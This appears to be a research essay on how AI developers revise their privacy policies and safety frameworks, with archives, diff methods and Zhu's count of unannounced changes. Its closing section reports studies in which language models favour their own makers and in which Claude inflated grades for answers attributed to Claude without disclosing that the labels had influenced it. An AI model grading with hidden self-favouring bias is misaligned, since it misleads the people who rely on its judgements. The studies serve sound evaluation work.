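In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) investigated whether companies changed their wording in response to machine readers. They estimated each company's machine readership from automated downloads of its filings and from how much of its stock belonged to investors equipped to use AI. Companies with many machine readers may differ from others in many ways, so it was difficult to show that those readers caused any change in wording.

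Cao and colleagues took advantage of a change in how machines judged tone. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published lists of words that are positive or negative in a financial context, and these became the usual way to score the tone of company reports. Companies could then look up which words would count against them. Cao and colleagues found that after the lists came out, companies with more machine readers began to cut back on the listed negative words more than other companies did, as would be expected if companies were writing for machines. A general fashion for cheerful reports would not explain the difference, because it would have affected both groups.

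Cao and colleagues found a similar response to BERT, a language model released in 2018 that takes account of context. Companies with more machine readers also produced filings that were easier for software to process. Their managers seemed to adapt their voices too, as audio software rated their speech as more positive and excited. According to the paper's published abstract, companies avoided negative words more when they needed outside finance and less when they faced a higher risk of lawsuits. Legal liability therefore seems to limit how far companies will adapt their language to algorithms.

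This kind of adaptation defeats some methods more easily than others. If a company writes "results below plan" where it used to write "losses", its tone score may improve, but a diff still shows the edit. Similarly, if outsiders graded AI safety frameworks by counting how often "will" became "may", a developer could keep every "will" but narrow the definition of a covered model, or move the commitment to another document. Developers can learn from a published scoring rule what to avoid, so a full list of edits, read by a person, is safer than a score. In their summary of the work, Cao and colleagues name manipulation as a possible result of the feedback between companies and the machines that read their reports.

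### Which conditions carry over to AI policies

The finance result depended on several features of company reporting that AI developers' policies have only in part or not at all.

| Condition in finance | AI developers' policies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory filing on fixed dates | Partly holds | Some law now covers safety frameworks, but developers largely choose when to revise their policies |
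| Standard sections | Partly holds | Frameworks share elements such as capability thresholds, but not a prescribed layout |
| Permanent public archive | Partly holds | The Internet Archive and some developers keep old versions, with gaps |
| Legal liability for omissions | Partly holds | The FTC can act on quiet changes to privacy policies; most other documents carry much weaker liability |
| Thousands of organisations | Absent | Only seven developers had published at least two labelled versions of a framework when Zhu compared them |
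| A price as the measured outcome | Absent | No comparable number records whether a developer kept its commitments |

Unchanged text in a 10-K is better evidence that the text is still accurate than unchanged text in an AI policy. Companies must file every year, so one that repeats last year's description of a lawsuit is stating again, under legal liability, that the description is accurate. A usage policy that has not changed for a year may still be accurate, or the developer may have forgotten about it. However, an edit to an AI policy may be more informative than an edit to a 10-K, because no deadline forced the developer to revisit the document.

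Standard sections seem helpful but not essential. Outside the United States, where companies design their own reports, the signal was still detectable, and a method that compared meaning detected it best. Better software can probably make up for some of the untidiness of AI policies too, but it can't recover a version that nobody saved.

*When Firms Open Up* provides some direct evidence on liability. It divided countries outside the United States by how strictly they regulate company disclosure. After adjusting for three risk factors, the gap in returns was 105 basis points a month in the stricter half and 50 in the more lenient half. The difference between the halves was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for more factors. The draft also compared countries by individual features of regulation. The gap differed by 74 basis points between countries with more and less independent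 supervisors, but by only 10 between countries that required more and less disclosure. Countries differ in many other ways, and the largest of several differences will tend to look impressive even if it arose by chance. Still, the pattern suggests that wording is more informative when a company fears an independent enforcer, and that requiring more disclosures may add little by itself.

The small number of AI developers is a harder problem. Suppose that ten of Zhu's nineteen version pairs weakened a commitment, and that developers later abandoned the relevant practice in six of those ten cases but in only one of the other nine. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, narrowly missing the usual 5% threshold. The actual evidence is weaker still, because several pairs come from the same company and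 are not independent. AI policies can therefore support case studies, but not yet the kind of statistical claim that *Lazy Prices* makes.

Share prices are a poor outcome measure for changes in AI developers' policies. Some developers belong to publicly traded companies, but an edit to a safety framework is a tiny part of what moves the price of Microsoft or Meta. Researchers have to track the developer's conduct instead, and much of the evidence is inside the company. One advantage of lacking a price is that traders can't erode the information's predictive value by profiting from it. But this also means nobody earns money by reading the changes, so someone else has to pay for the work.

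## Public archives of terms: how versions are captured and compared

Volunteers, university researchers and advocacy groups have done much of this work for AI developers' documents. One of their tools is Open Terms Archive, free software that downloads the terms of online services, stores each version and publishes the differences. Any group can run it on its own server to track the documents it chooses. The project calls each set of documents a collection, and people can search all the public collections together.

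### From a web page to a published diff

To track a document with Open Terms Archive, a contributor first writes a declaration, a short file that gives the service's name, the type of document, the address of the page and the part of the page that contains the terms. In the example on the archive's website, the declaration for Facebook's terms of service selects the main content block inside the article, which leaves out the menus and footer. The type depends on the document's subject rather than its title, so researchers can compare different companies' privacy policies.

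Several times a day, a program downloads the page and stores the copy as a snapshot. Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* describes how the program then cleans the text in three steps. First, it keeps only the declared part of the page. Second, it removes anything from that part that does not belong to the terms, such as advertisements, pictures and navigation links. Third, it filters out details that change constantly without affecting the meaning, such as relative dates ("updated three days ago") and tracking codes in links.

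Without this cleaning, the archive would fill up with false changes. Open Terms Archive's *Declaring terms* includes an example from Facebook, where a link ended in a long code that kept changing even though its destination stayed the same. On Reddit, a drop-down list of other policies appeared as a line of text above the user agreement. On Twitter, the extracted terms included a paragraph that visitors could not see.

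If the cleaned text differs from the last stored version, the program saves it as a new version, labelled with the date and time. It also keeps the original snapshots, so a contributor who later finds a mistake in the declaration can correct it and extract the versions again.

The final step is to publish the diff. The sample diff on the project's website concerns the face recognition templates that Facebook makes from users' photos. Facebook went from saying that these templates "may constitute" data with special protection under the law of the user's country to saying that they "are" such data under EU law. The software marks the changed words, but a person has to recognise that Facebook now admits what it had described only as a possibility.

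ConductAtlas, the commercial tracker whose alert about a language menu came up earlier, also sends alerts about other changes to parts of a page that aren't policy text. Its *Change record* (2026) for 25 June logs the removal of a list of languages from the top of OpenAI's usage policies, and on 29 June the service logged the list's return. Including the one on 23 May, these were three alerts in under six weeks that involved no change to the rules. On 11 August, ConductAtlas logged changes to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and to the GPT-5 system card (a report on the model's testing) because the featured articles on those pages had changed. It rated all of these changes as low in severity, but a reader who gets many such alerts is more likely to overlook an important one.

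### What the volunteers tracked and found

Open Terms Archive has had two collections on generative AI. A law clinic at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, created the first to study how well AI services complied with draft laws, and volunteers took it over when the research project ended. It ran from 26 September 2023 to 1 December 2025 and tracked 141 documents from 48 services. The current collection began on 11 November 2025 and checks 56 documents from 12 services twice a day from a server in Bremen. At least 36 services in the old collection are missing from the new one, and unless another collection covers them, their recorded history stops in December 2025.

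Contributors write short memos about changes they consider significant. One memo, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), describes Anthropic's privacy policy revision of 29 August 2025. Anthropic had previously trained its models on users' conversations only if they switched on a setting, but the new policy allowed it to do so unless they switched the setting off. Anthropic had emailed users about the main changes. The memo also covers details that users might have skipped, such as the addition of device location to the data Anthropic collects automatically.

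Several of the changes reported in Open Terms Archive's *Memos* (2026) involve deletions. In December 2025, Facebook and Instagram extended their privacy policies to let Meta use people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertising. The same revisions removed an assurance that Meta would not share identifying information, such as usernames, with third parties unless users had included it in their messages to the AI. In January 2026, the satellite internet service Starlink began allowing the use of personal information to train AI models and dropped a statement that it did not knowingly sell user information. The contributor who spotted the deletion noted that it leaves open whether Starlink now does so.

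Earlier memos record developers both dropping and adding commitments. According to Open Terms Archive, the writing service Copy.AI dropped its commitment to the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which sets rules for transferring personal data across the Atlantic, in October 2023. Murf, a voice generator, committed to the same framework two and a half weeks later. Contributors choose which changes to write about, so the memos can't be used to measure how often developers weaken or strengthen their terms.

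The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, runs a monitor called Watchtower that depends more heavily on human judgement. Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that it tracks both changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Its staff publish an analysis of what they find and question the companies. For example, when Google released a much stronger version of its Gemini 3 Deep Think mode in February 2026, they asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Comparing policy texts would not have prompted that question, because it concerned Google's conduct.

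Watchtower complements Open Terms Archive, whose current AI collection focuses on how providers regulate the use of their products. But Watchtower's analyses reflect a point of view. Gallagher argues that a system of self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules", and a reader who doubts this needs the original texts to check each case.

### Sentence-level edits in privacy policies

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines what developers usually change, which a memo about one revision cannot show. It covers 11 providers in five countries, with 74 versions of chatbot privacy policies up to August 2025 and 115 supplementary documents, such as help articles and data processing agreements. Google and Meta contributed only supplementary documents because their main privacy policies cover the entire company.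 OpenAI accounted for 22 of the 74 versions, Anthropic for 13 and Mistral, a French developer, for 12.

To find the changes, the researchers split each policy into sentences and compared every version with the next one:

1. The program ignores sentences that are identical in both versions.
2. It takes each remaining old sentence and finds the most similar new sentence that does not yet have a partner. If the pair scores above 0.5, the program labels it a modification. Otherwise, it labels the old sentence a deletion.
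3. It labels any new sentence still without a partner an addition.

A standard tool in the programming language Python calculates the score. It uses the same formula as the word-overlap score in the first section, but on ordinary text it counts matching characters instead of words. Tao and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5 after inspecting pilot results by hand. A lower threshold would pair more unrelated sentences, while a higher one would split more reworded sentences into a deletion and an unconnected addition. The threshold also affects the total number of edits, since a pair just above it counts as one edit and a pair just below it counts as two.

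This procedure found 3,463 edits, or roughly 50 per revision. Two of the researchers then assigned each edit to a topic, such as data collection or model training, and agreed on 92.8% of the edits. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.92. That is very high, but the task was fairly easy because most edits were additions and related ones often appeared together. The labels record only the topic of an edit, not whether it strengthened or weakened a commitment.

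People agree less often when they have to work out what terms mean. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) had pairs of readers answer 59 questions about the terms of each of six AI services, such as who is liable for a chatbot's output. The readers gave conflicting answers in 29 cases, and only one reported an answer in another 57, which together make up roughly a quarter of the total. An adjudicator with experience of legal terms resolved all of these cases, but few volunteer projects could assign two readers and an adjudicator to every revision.

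The largest share of edits to the privacy policies concerned what data the provider itself collects and how it uses them. Sections for particular countries or groups, such as Californians and children, also changed often. Some edits changed only one word. Mistral replaced "best practices" with "good practices" in its claim about how it filters out personal information. OpenAI added "only" to a limit on when it stores personal information. In its European policy, it removed "may" from "we may aggregate" and later put it back.

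To see what prompted the revisions, Tao and colleagues compared them with a timeline of 18 product releases and regulatory actions. Policies tended to change when a product launched. In December 2023, for instance, as Mistral launched its product, it replaced a statement that it did not collect private or customer data with an explanation of what data it collected. Responses to regulators took longer. Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and a month later OpenAI added explanations of its legal grounds for processing data. The Irish regulator went to court in August 2024 over the use of Europeans' posts on X to train xAI's chatbot Grok, and xAI added a section for European users nearly three months later.

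Tao and colleagues present these as correlations, not proof of cause. OpenAI published 22 versions of its policy in a little over four years, or about one every two or three months, so some would have fallen close to a launch or an investigation by coincidence. The Italian and Irish cases are more convincing because the new text addressed the regulators' complaints. A US executive order on AI in 2023 had no visible effect on the policies, perhaps because it was directed mostly at federal agencies.

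### A deleted number in a 10,000-word document

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Google DeepMind changed the threshold's description of AI progress from "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to "substantially accelerating from ...".

Under the old wording, if outsiders could agree on a measure of AI progress, they could test whether it had doubled compared with a stated period. The threshold was not exact, because the "e.g." made doubling only an example. The new wording doesn't specify how much acceleration counts as substantial or which years to compare it with, so the company decides both.

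The old phrase has seven words and the new one has five. They share four words in the same order ("substantially", "accelerating", "from" and "rates"), so their word overlap is:

> 2 × 4 / (7 + 5) = 0.67

Counting characters instead gives 0.72. Both figures are above 0.5, so Tao and colleagues' method would pair the phrases as a modification, and a reader would see them side by side.

As with the invented framework in the first section, the edit barely affects a similarity score for the whole document. If nothing else changed in a 10,000-word document, removing three words and adding one would give 2 × 9,997 / (10,000 + 9,998), or 0.9998. Changing the spelling of two words would also give 0.9998. Version 3.1 of the framework did make a spelling change, from "organisations" to "organizations". Someone ranking documents by similarity score could not tell the loss of a threshold's only number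 from a switch to American spelling.

A plain diff reports the change but gives every edit the same prominence. If the revision also changed the spelling of 60 words and renumbered 40 footnotes, the threshold change would be one of 101 entries. Sorting the entries by length would not help much, since this one involves only four words. A program could flag every deleted number, but it would also flag the footnotes and would miss a threshold that the developer had weakened without changing a number. Language models can do some of the sorting. The newsletter Somantix Ledger (2026), for example, uses several to summarise each diff, and a person then checks and edits the result.

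### When the capture fails

All these methods need a faithful copy of both versions. Open Terms Archive's *Declarations maintenance* lists three ways tracking can fail. Terms become "unreachable" when the page moves or the service blocks the program, "unextractable" when the program can no longer find the declared part of the page, for instance after a redesign, and "noisy" when irrelevant changes get past the filters. Readers can see noise, but in the other two cases new versions stop appearing, just as they would if the policy had not changed.

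The web addresses of policies change often enough to cause trouble. After OpenAI moved its privacy policy to a different part of its website, Tao and colleagues had to search the site's older structure to find earlier versions. Some links also lead to the wrong place. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Terms of (Ab)Use* website, which accompanies the study by Pandit and colleagues, the link to Microsoft's Copilot terms led to a general marketing page. The researchers confirmed this on several devices and browsers. Google's terms linked to a list of additional terms for particular services, but the list's entry for Gemini linked back to the original terms.

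A service's terms can consist of several documents. Pandit and colleagues identified 21 documents for the six services they studied, ranging from one for Mistral's Le Chat to seven for ChatGPT. A program that tracked only the main page would miss changes to the other documents. It would also record moved text as deleted, such as the section on European privacy rights that xAI moved to a separate addendum in February 2025.

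Safety frameworks are usually published as PDF files. Open Terms Archive can track these, and its *Contributing terms* requires a contributor to supply only the address. But developers often publish a new version as a new file. Versions 3 and 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework are separate PDFs, so a program that monitored only the address of version 3 would not detect version 3.1. Someone has to notice the new file, or the program has to monitor the page that links to it. Commercial trackers have gaps here too. In October 2026, ConductAtlas listed 59 AI platforms, but its entry for Google DeepMind was still marked "Monitoring pending".

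Automated trackers also have trouble capturing information that a company moves to another page or puts behind a login or request form. Mistral, for example, moved details of its outside service providers from its privacy policy to its Trust Center, a part of its website for security and compliance information. A tracker can follow such a move only if someone updates the declaration, and it may not be able to follow at all if the new page requires a login.

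Regional versions are easy to miss because a tracker usually retrieves only the version shown to visitors from one place. In January 2026, contributors to Open Terms Archive detected a change to X's rules on automated enforcement only in the text for the United Kingdom. In the same month TikTok, whose terms had applied worldwide with a few local paragraphs, introduced a separate version for the United States. Contributors caught both changes because the archive tracks the largest platforms separately in several countries. Its generative AI collection covers only the European Union, so it would miss a change that an AI developer made only to its American terms.

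Researchers who study past versions of policies mostly depend on the Internet Archive, which saves pages at irregular intervals. Its copies can be incomplete, and downloads can fail. Tao and colleagues had their program retry up to three times after an error, waiting five seconds between attempts, and discarded any file that was still faulty. A missing version can hide a change completely. If the Internet Archive had not saved the version of OpenAI's European policy without the "may", researchers would have compared the versions before and after it, which match on that point, and would not have known that OpenAI had ever made the firmer statement.

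Gaps between copies also make a change harder to date. If the copies from 1 April and 1 June differ, the developer could have made the edit on any day in between, before or after an investigation that began in May. Tao and colleagues' timeline uses the dates of the copies, which do not always match when the policies took effect, so the delays they report are approximate. Open Terms Archive downloads documents twice a day, which narrows the uncertainty to about half a day, but only for documents that a contributor had declared before the change.

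## Safety frameworks across the industry: how much change goes unannounced

Most readers of a safety framework will never compare two versions of it. They will rely on the developer's changelog or announcement to learn what changed, so it matters how much those accounts leave out. The Midas Project's Watchtower had logged edits that AI companies did not announce, but nobody had systematically measured how common they were. Zhu compared developers' accounts of their revisions with the texts and calculated what share of the material changes someone reading only the account would miss.

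### Which revisions the study covers

The collection contains 43 framework files from twelve developers, counting replaced files separately, and nine companion documents. Zhu identified versions from the developers' own pages where possible, then from announcements and the Internet Archive, and never inferred a missing version from a gap in the numbering. Each stored file has a hash, a short code computed from its contents. Any change to the file changes the code, so other researchers can confirm they are reading the same text.

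Only Anthropic published redlines, for five of the 19 version pairs. Six revisions came with an itemised changelog and four with a narrative account, usually a blog post. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve of the 19 pairs of versions: five with itemised accounts of the changes, three with narrative accounts, and xAI's four. The main count excludes the redlined pairs because a redline shows every change. It also excludes one early revision each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The twelve pairs yielded 710 commitments, 173 of which were new in the later version.

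### How a change gets its label

The coder takes each commitment in the older version and looks for the passage in the newer one that covers the same subject. A commitment that has moved to another section still counts as the same one. The coder then records whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. "Relocated" means that it now appears only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. The coder also searches the newer version for commitments that the older one lacked.

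Coders follow a written codebook for recurring questions. It ranks "must", "will" and plain statements of practice ("we test") above "aim to", which ranks above "may", which ranks above "recommend". Replacing "we will test" with "we aim to test" is therefore a material change, while replacing it with "we test" is not. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material because the list defines what the commitment covers, whereas a list that begins with "for example" only illustrates the commitment. When a developer strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another, the coder records it as weakened.

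The last step is to read the developer's account of the revision and ask whether someone who had read nothing else would know that this commitment had changed in this direction. Three cases show the possible answers:

- Naver, a South Korean internet company, used to aim to evaluate its AI systems every quarter, and sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Its 2026 framework drops that rule, and its press release explains that separate criteria for context, use case and impact now replace the single performance-based one. The change counts as announced.
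- Microsoft had promised to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve, and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader learns that the schedule changed but not that the discussions could become half as frequent, so the change is partially announced.
- OpenAI reduced a commitment on outside access to its models to a discretionary clause, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this. The change is silent.

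Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research, which lost its only number, falls into the middle group. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels. Readers of the announcement would know where to look, but they would expect this definition to have become more precise, when it became less so. The same revision also narrowed the threshold, which had applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development and now applies only to one that "has been used" to do so. A model that could accelerate AI development but had not yet been used for it would no longer meet the description. Zhu's note on the change mentions only the lost number, so a single coded change can contain more than one loosening.

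The strict and lenient versions of Zhu's silent revision rate differ only in how they treat partial announcements:

> strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes
>
> lenient rate = silent / all material changes

OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework, from the 2023 Beta to version 2 in 2025, contained 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of them, did not mention 10, and partially announced 14, meaning that its changelog only hinted at the change and a reader would have to follow up in the text. The strict rate of unannounced change, which counts partial announcements as unannounced, is 0.57 (24 of 42). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes OpenAI did not mention, is 0.24 (10 of 42).

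### How much the accounts left out

Developers made 392 material changes across the eight traced revisions that came with an account. On the strict reading, 252 of these changes were silent (64%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). On the lenient reading, 118 were silent (30%, interval 26% to 35%). Developers fully announced 140 changes (36%).

| Revision | Form of account | Items listed | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
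|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | Itemised | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
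| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | Itemised | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |

Anthropic's and Meta's revisions account for 246 of the 392 changes, but they do not drive the overall result. If each revision counts equally, the average strict rate is 66%. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the changes as independent, whereas all the changes in one revision depend on the same changelog. The range in the table, from 48% to 86%, gives a better idea of what to expect from the next revision.

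The figures also leave out xAI, which made 88 material changes without publishing any account of them. Zhu treats xAI's rate as undefined because there is no account to check the changes against. Someone who wants to know how often developers told the public about changes could reasonably count all 88 as silent, which would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. If a developer changes five commitments in its security section and its changelog identifies only one, four of the five changes are silent, but a count by section treats the security change as announced. Zhu repeated the calculation for 170 sections, treating a section as announced if the account identified any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The strict rate is 58% if a section counts as silent when most of its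 changes are silent. The rate by commitment is more useful to a customer who relies on a particular promise. A journalist deciding which parts of a new version to read closely can use the rate by section, but would still get no clear pointer to about half of the changed sections.

Zhu has no equivalent figure for another industry's standards, so 64% might be typical of any long technical document whose authors summarise their revisions. Every material change also counts equally, whether it affects a pause in development or the timing of an internal meeting. The rate therefore measures how incomplete the accounts are, but is a much weaker guide to how important the missing changes were.

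### Long accounts and itemised accounts

Itemised changelogs left slightly less change unannounced than narrative accounts such as blog posts, with strict rates of 61% and 70% respectively. To test whether the gap could be a coincidence, Zhu considered all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions "narrative". The gap was at least as large as the real one in 13% of them, so the eight revisions cannot show that the form of the account made a difference.

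Writing a longer account of the changes helped even less. Anthropic's account of its move to version 3.0 was the longest, at 14,274 words, and left 67% of the changes unannounced on the strict reading. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was 358 words long and had the lowest share of unannounced changes on that reading. Long accounts mostly explained why a developer had changed its approach, and readers can follow that explanation without learning which commitments changed.

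Zhu finds that the strict rate is more closely connected with the number of separate items an account lists than with its number of words. Across the eight revisions, the rank correlation is −0.58 for items and −0.24 for words. A correlation of −1 would mean that more items always went with a lower rate of unannounced change. This makes sense, because a developer can identify more changes in twelve bullet points than in three.

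But the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. With only eight revisions, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. All three narrative accounts contained three items, the lowest number, so the correlation partly repeats the comparison between narrative and itemised accounts, which was inconclusive. Among the five itemised accounts, the correlation is only about −0.1. The accounts with the highest and lowest strict rates, Microsoft's and Google DeepMind's for version 3.1, both listed six items. The most important factor is probably whether each item is specific enough to identify a commitment and how it changed, and the number of items measures this only roughly.

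Redlines avoid the problem because a program can generate them without anyone deciding what to mention. To check that they work as expected, Zhu traced one redlined revision, Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes. Anthropic's changelog and version-history entry, taken together, left out two of the five on the strict reading and one on the lenient. But the redline did not identify which edits were material, and Anthropic published nothing explaining whether two of the changes had tightened or loosened the policy. This is one small revision from one company, so it confirms that redlines are complete but does not show how useful readers would find one after a major rewrite.

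### Weakened commitments and new ones

Excluding entirely new commitments, Zhu counted 306 material changes across all twelve traced pairs, including xAI's. In 230 of them, or 75% (confidence interval 70% to 80%), the developer weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Dropping any one developer leaves the share between 67% and 78%, and excluding the 54 changes that went in both directions gives 70%. In nine of the twelve pairs, more changes weakened commitments than strengthened them.

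The three-quarters figure for weakenings leaves out the 173 new commitments, 57 of which came from Meta's 2026 revision. Counting all 173, weakenings make up about 48% of material changes. The new commitments don't necessarily compensate for the weakenings, since a promise to write another report is a poor substitute for a promise to halt deployment. Some of the additions may also not be new. Naver's 2024 framework exists publicly only as a summary page in English, so commitments that look new in the full 2026 text may just have been left out of the summary.

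Human reviewers have also described fuller documents with weaker central promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had updated and expanded their frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, is not a neutral observer, and its reviewers graded companies instead of tracing individual commitments. Their conclusions still lend some support to Zhu's finding about the direction of change.

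Developers were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The difference appears in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account. In Google DeepMind's move to version 3.1, all six weakenings were silent, compared with two of the ten strengthenings. In other revisions, the difference is based on very few cases. OpenAI strengthened only two commitments. Anthropic's version 3.0 strengthened four, and nearly the same share of weakenings (77%) and strengthenings (75%) were silent.

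On the lenient reading, the difference disappears. Developers gave no hint of 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a gap that could easily arise by chance. But they fully announced 48% of strengthenings, compared with 30% of weakenings.

Some of this difference may come from how the codebook treats changes with mixed effects. If a developer strengthens a commitment in one respect, weakens it in another and mentions only the improvement, the codebook counts the change as a weakening that the developer did not fully announce. That is a fair description of what the reader was told, but it may have contributed to the difference. The usual significance test (p = 0.022) also treats every change as independent, so it makes the result look firmer than it is.

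Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, argued that in a specialised organisation nobody sees the full extent of its departures from its own standards. Similarly, the people who write a changelog may record the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest. This would explain why accounts are incomplete, but not why they are incomplete more often for weakenings. Other sociologists have argued that organisations present themselves to outsiders more favourably than their practice warrants, which would explain the difference. Zhu thinks the second explanation fits better, but draws no conclusion about anyone's intentions, because the staff who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures. The difference is only in how fully developers described a change, so enthusiasm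 seems at least as likely a cause as concealment.

### Adaptation and weakening look alike from outside

Even with a complete list of changes, readers could not tell whether a developer had good reasons for them. Stelling and colleagues faced this problem when Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while the researchers were scoring them. The team had assessed every framework against the same 65 criteria, so it could see which edits lowered a score.

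Several of Google DeepMind's edits in version 3.0 made its framework less specific. Version 2.0 listed sources that the company's monitoring of released models should draw on, such as incidents of misuse and continued testing, while version 3.0 refers only to "post-market monitoring". The company had said it "will" update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to use, but now says it "may" do so if monitoring makes this necessary. It also replaced three named councils with an unnamed "appropriate governance function". xAI's changes included dropping its commitment to outside testing of its safeguards.

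Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may make edits like these because it has learned that its original commitment was badly designed, because it wants to simplify the public description while keeping the practice, or because it has decided to do less. They suggest that a changelog giving the developer's reasons would help readers tell these explanations apart. Google DeepMind announced version 3.0, but according to Zhu, it did not fully announce any of that revision's 17 weakenings.

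Human researchers did this scoring, so it offers a partial check on Zhu's method. The two studies are not fully independent, because Zhu used several of the same edits as worked examples in the codebook. Their findings on Anthropic's version 3.0 seem to conflict but can both be right. Stelling and colleagues cite it as evidence that developers can revise their frameworks more openly, because Anthropic explained at length why it had given up its unilateral commitments to pause. Zhu finds that the same explanation left 58 of 86 material changes unannounced on the strict reading. Anthropic justified its most important change but did not list most of the others, so a reader could judge its reasoning on pausing but would need a diff to find the rest.

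### Language models as judges of policy changes

Zhu compared 710 commitments across versions and accounts, doing much of the work with Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a first set of labels from the codebook, with supporting quotations for each. A check against the source texts confirmed that the quotations were accurate, but it didn't show that the labels were right. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the commitments individually and spot-checked 45 of the remaining 466, changing one.

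Three further runs of the same model agreed well with one another but used the "partially announced" label far more often than Zhu had. Zhu re-examined all 249 commitments on which any run disagreed, had fresh copies of the model label them again without seeing the earlier answers, and reviewed the remaining conflicts. These steps moved 84 changes from "silent" to "partially announced". The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. An apparent difference between narrative and itemised accounts also weakened.

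The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how much of a hint counts as an announcement. If Zhu had stopped after the first review, the paper would have reported that developers gave no indication of more than half of their changes. Zhu deserves credit for publishing the earlier figures and for corrections that made the paper's main claim less dramatic.

As a final check, two other Claude models labelled a sample of fifty commitments. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, discounts agreement that would occur by chance:

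> α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and Krippendorff recommends at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The two models scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's labels on whether a change was material. Both scored 0.92 on what had happened to the commitment, such as whether the developer had weakened or removed it. But they scored only 0.59 and 0.60, below the threshold, on whether the developer had announced the change. Their labels matched Zhu's in about 76% of the 33 relevant cases, and roughly 41% would have matched by chance, so alpha is 1 − 0.24/0.59, or 0.59. With so few cases, the intervals are wide, running from about 0.3 to 0.8.

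Nearly all of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, the distinction that determines the strict rate. They had a modest effect on the totals. In the sample, the strict rates were 52% and 55% using the two models' labels and 58% using Zhu's. It seems safe to say that developers failed to clearly identify at least half of their changes, but the 64% figure could move by several points with a different reader.

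Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than agreement between people would be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. This was more common when the models were accurate or came from the same developer, and all of Zhu's coders were accurate models from Anthropic. The coders also followed a codebook written by Zhu, whose hypothesis the study was testing. No other human labelled any of the data, which Zhu names as the study's most serious limitation.

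The choice of Claude raises a further concern because 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's own policy. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested how 21 models from seven companies discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies. It found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek discussed their own makers' controversies more favourably than those of other companies, but found no evidence of this for models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The effects were fairly small. The largest, for xAI, was 0.15 on a scale from 0 (equal treatment) to 1 (complete partiality).

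*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to what Zhu's coders did. AI coding agents graded a file of written answers that all came from one model but were attributed to different models. Claude gave higher marks to answers attributed to an older Claude model than to those attributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and mostly did not disclose that the labels had influenced it. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude, but not in OpenAI's equivalent agent. A detailed codebook probably allows less favouritism than a request to grade answers, but neither study tested that.

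Zhu's results show no obvious favouritism towards Anthropic. The strict rate is 62% for Anthropic's revisions and 66% for everyone else's. Claude and Zhu together labelled 88% of Anthropic's traced changes as weakenings, compared with 67% for the other developers. But nobody knows what an unbiased coder would have found, so a bias of a few percentage points in Anthropic's favour could easily have gone unnoticed. Removing company names from the texts would help only a little, because a model would probably recognise such well-known policies. Adding other developers' models as coders would be a better safeguard, especially if each model's labels for its own maker's policy were compared with the rest.

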